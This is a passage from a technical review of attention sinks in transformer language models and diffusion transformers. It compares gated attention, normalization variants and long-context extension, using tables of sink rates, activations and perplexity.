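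Suppose $b=3$, so the extra entry is 20.1. In the four-token example, the exponentials of the scores add up to 7.44, so the four tokens together get 7.44/27.5, or 27%, of the weight, and the output shrinks from (1.54, 2.46) to (0.42, 0.67). If the second token matched the query well and had a score of 6 instead of 1, the exponentials would add up to 408 and the tokens would get 95% of the weight. The same constant thus shrinks the head's output a lot when no token matches the query well, but only slightly when one does.

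Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, showed that this is a gate in another form. Let $S_i$ be the sum of the exponentials for token $i$. The extra entry multiplies the ordinary output by

$$g_i=\frac{S_i}{S_i+e^b}=\sigma(\ln S_i-b)$$

which is 1 minus the weight of the extra entry. An ordinary sink with a value of zero rescales a head's output in the same way, by a factor of $1-\alpha_{i1}$. Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value to exactly zero in trained models and found a negligible loss of performance.

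A gate and a sink therefore do nearly the same thing to a head's output, and both explanations predict that one can replace the other. However, an explicit gate's factor depends only on the token's current vector, whereas a sink's factor also depends, through $\ln S_i$, on how many tokens are visible. If all scores are 0 and $b=3$, the sink's factor is 0.17 for 4 tokens and 0.98 for 1,000. When many tokens are visible, a head can therefore stay inactive only by pushing its other scores down, as with the softmax variant that Xiao and colleagues tried. An explicit gate avoids this problem.

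Sink-free models still have many inactive heads. Fu and colleagues averaged the factor $g$ over many tokens for each head of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-Next 80B, which uses explicit gates. In all three, some heads had consistently high averages and many had very low ones. We would expect this if models need limited mixing, but also if most heads are useful only occasionally. Performance improved when the researchers penalized uneven use of heads during training, so some of the inactivity may be wasted capacity. But the penalty applies to differences between heads, so total mixing may not have increased.

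### Which gates make sinks unnecessary

We learn more from the gates that fail to replace the sink than from those that succeed. The table shows results for the 15-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues, with the largest activation averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
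| Separate for each head and entry | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the output | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every token | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

A gate shared by all heads lets each token reduce its whole attention update, which should make sinks unnecessary if they serve only to limit mixing. Yet with such a gate, the first token still received 30% of the attention. Sun and colleagues found a similar result in their 7-billion-parameter models. A single gate per token and layer lowered the sink rate from 46% to 31%, while a separate gate for each head lowered it to 6%. Perplexity stayed between 10.1 and 10.2 in all three cases. Models evidently use sinks to control heads individually, as the no-op account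 predicts.

Qiu and colleagues write that a shared gate or a gate on the values doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but by their own figures both reduce it by more than a third. The part of the sink that a shared gate removes may have limited the total update. It could also come from heads that are inactive at the same tokens, so that one gate can turn them all off.

The gate must also respond to the text. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the sink rate stayed between 41% and 44% when the gate was the same for every token, and it was 41% when the gate depended only on a token's position. The rate fell to 31% when the gate depended only on which word the token was. The word alone is apparently enough to determine whether some heads should act, while for others the context is also needed.

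An experiment that shrank every token's attention output by the same amount would separate the two explanations, and the constant gates come close to this. In the table, a gate shared by all tokens averaged 0.34 and left most of the sink in place. But the model could compensate by enlarging its output matrices, so we can't tell whether mixing fell at all. An experiment would have to fix the size of the update to settle this.

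When Sun and colleagues replaced all feed-forward networks with further attention layers, which gives tokens more opportunities to mix, the sink rate rose from 46% to 74%. This is consistent with over-mixing, but the extra mixing may not have caused the increase. The rate rose almost as much, to 69%, when they added no attention layers and only changed the feed-forward networks to an older design.

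### Depth, training stability and long texts

If sinks were the only protection against over-mixing, removing them should do more harm in deeper models. Qiu and colleagues trained 28-layer and 48-layer models with the same number of parameters on 400 billion tokens. Adding the gate lowered perplexity by 0.10 in the shallower model and by 0.13 in the deeper one. These are single runs, and the gate itself can limit mixing, but the deeper model didn't need a sink once it had a gate.

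The gate also made training more stable. Doubling the learning rate for the 48-layer model raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with one. In a run on a trillion tokens with larger batches, the ungated model failed to train at the high rate, while the gated model reached its best result at that rate.

This is probably due to the loss of massive activations rather than sinks. The researchers suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. They also got the ordinary model to work at the doubled rate by normalizing the output of each attention and feed-forward part, which removes most of the massive activations but leaves sinks in place.

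To handle long texts, they continued training the 1.7-billion-parameter models on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which adjusts RoPE's rotations. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks.

| Text length | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary, with YaRN | Gated, with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
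| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models performed almost equally well at 32,000 tokens. A model can therefore learn to use long contexts without sinks, which contradicts a literal reading of Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary. The result is still consistent with a weaker claim, that models need some way to limit attention's output in long contexts, because the gate provides one.

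The gated model's large advantage appeared only after YaRN. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the ordinary model relies on a sink whose strength no longer fits once YaRN changes the rotations, while the gate doesn't depend on the rotations. If so, the advantage reflects how well each mechanism tolerates that change rather than how much the tokens mix.

### Separating sinks from massive activations

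Gates tend to remove sinks and massive activations together, but other changes affect the two differently. Sun and colleagues measured both in models that differed mainly in normalization. An ordinary model normalizes the input to each attention or feed-forward layer. Sandwich normalization also normalizes the layer's output before the residual connection adds it to the residual stream. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squeezes each entry into a fixed range, independently of the other entries. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show a gate and training without early positions in the loss.

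| Model | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalization | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, input normalized only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Separate gate for each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The three changes to normalization remove most or nearly all of the massive activations but keep the sinks. Training only on late positions removes the sinks, at least those on the first token, but keeps the massive activations. The early sinks in Qwen3 also formed without massive activations, which agrees with the normalization results. With DynamicTanh, the first token was still the sink, and Sun and colleagues say only that the model achieves this through "alternative strategies".

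Sandwich normalization rescales the heads' combined output to a fixed length, so sinks in all heads at once can't leave a token almost unchanged. If every head's output shrinks by a factor of ten, the normalization enlarges the result by a factor of ten. A sink can still reduce one head's share of the update relative to the others. The sink rate hardly changed with sandwich normalization, which suggests that this balance between heads matters more than the size of the total update. The over-mixing explanation could still hold, because a constant vector from one head could take up most of the fixed length and leave little room for information from other tokens.

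Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, took a much less favourable view of removing normalization. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Replacing normalization with DynamicTanh raised the loss from 1.96 to 2.22, a very large increase. (The paper reports an increase of 0.259, but that is relative to the gated model; relative to the ordinary model, it is 0.252.) Adding gates to both the attention output and the DynamicTanh step reduced the loss to 1.97.

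The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. The DynamicTanh model of Qiu and colleagues trained successfully only at a rate of 0.0005, while their ordinary model used 0.0043. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003, a rate at which both kinds of model may train successfully. If so, DynamicTanh itself does little harm but prevents the use of the high learning rates that benefit an ordinary model. The two teams also used models of different sizes, which have different optimal learning rates.

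According to Qiu and colleagues, large activations and attention sinks function similarly because both use normalization to shrink everything else. For a token with the vector (10, 1, 1, 1), normalization divides each entry by the root of their mean square, 5.07, and gives (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). If the first entry had been 1, the others would have stayed at 1 instead of shrinking to a fifth. A learned scaling factor, 0.004 in one trained model, then nearly erases the large entry. The large entry therefore shrinks the others but contributes almost nothing itself, like a sink with a high attention weight and a small value.

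They call such entries residual sinks if they occur in the same position of nearly every token's vector. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next both have them, although GPT-OSS has no attention sinks on real tokens and Qwen3-Next has only weak ones. Large activations are evidently essential for training only when the model has no gate. When the researchers capped all activations at 100, the ordinary model failed to train. A model with gated attention trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003.

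### Suppressing sinks in image generators

Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise from a random pattern in many steps. They have no causal mask, so the first token has no special position. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, found that in Stable Diffusion 3 the first token received the most attention less than 0.2% of the time. The most attended token was usually a text-prompt token. Even in the layer where attention was most concentrated, the most attended token received only about 9.5% of it.

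These sinks influence the image but are not necessary for a good one. For 553 prompts, the researchers blocked attention to each head's top token at every step. Blocking it in one or three layers did not measurably change how well the images matched the prompts. Blocking the top five tokens in one layer slightly lowered a score that predicts human preferences. The images changed about six times as much as when the researchers blocked the same number of random tokens.

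A language model, by contrast, can fail badly when it loses its sink. But the comparison provides little evidence about over-mixing, because the image model's sinks are much weaker and most of its layers kept them. Wu and Summa also used a model that was already trained, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if a diffusion model were trained without sinks from the start.

### Whether tokens mix more without sinks

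If the over-mixing explanation is right, a gated model that limits mixing without sinks should keep its tokens about as distinct as an ordinary model does. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports the closest measurements. It compares the attention output before and after the gate in each layer of a gated model with 1 billion parameters, using 16 texts of 512 tokens.

After the gate, the output varied in more independent directions, so the tokens' updates had become less alike. The gate also shrank the updates. Among the 64 strongest patterns of variation across tokens, those most closely tied to heavily attended tokens kept 4.7% of their squared length and those least tied to them kept 4.4%, so both shrank to about a fifth of their original length.

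To test whether uniform shrinking could explain the greater variety, the paper replaced each token's gate with its average over all entries. This removed most of the increase in variety, so most of it must come from the gate scaling entries differently. A sink with a value of zero shrinks all entries equally, so a gate seems able to keep updates distinct in a way that such a sink can't.

These measurements fit the idea that a sink-free model limits mixing by other means, but they compare outputs before and after the gate in the same model. Because that model learned to rely on the gate, its output before the gate doesn't show what an ordinary model's output looks like. The measurements also cover only the update, before the residual connection adds it to the token's old vector.

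The same paper compares matched models trained with and without a gate, using the design of Pythia 410M and 15 billion tokens. Average attention to the first token was 8.4% in the ordinary model and 1.3% in the gated one. Simple classifiers trained on individual layers' vectors predicted the next token about equally well for both models. Losing the sink therefore didn't destroy information needed for prediction, although the ordinary model's sink was already weak.

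None of these studies measures how similar whole token vectors are, or how far the effects of a changed word spread, in matched models with and without sinks. Such a comparison is feasible because Qiu and colleagues have released an ordinary and a gated model with 1 billion parameters each. Both work normally, so the changed-word test would avoid the damage that removing a BOS token can cause. If changes spread much further in the gated model without making its predictions worse, it would be hard to maintain that sinks exist to prevent over-mixing. If changes spread equally little in both models, both explanations would remain plausible.
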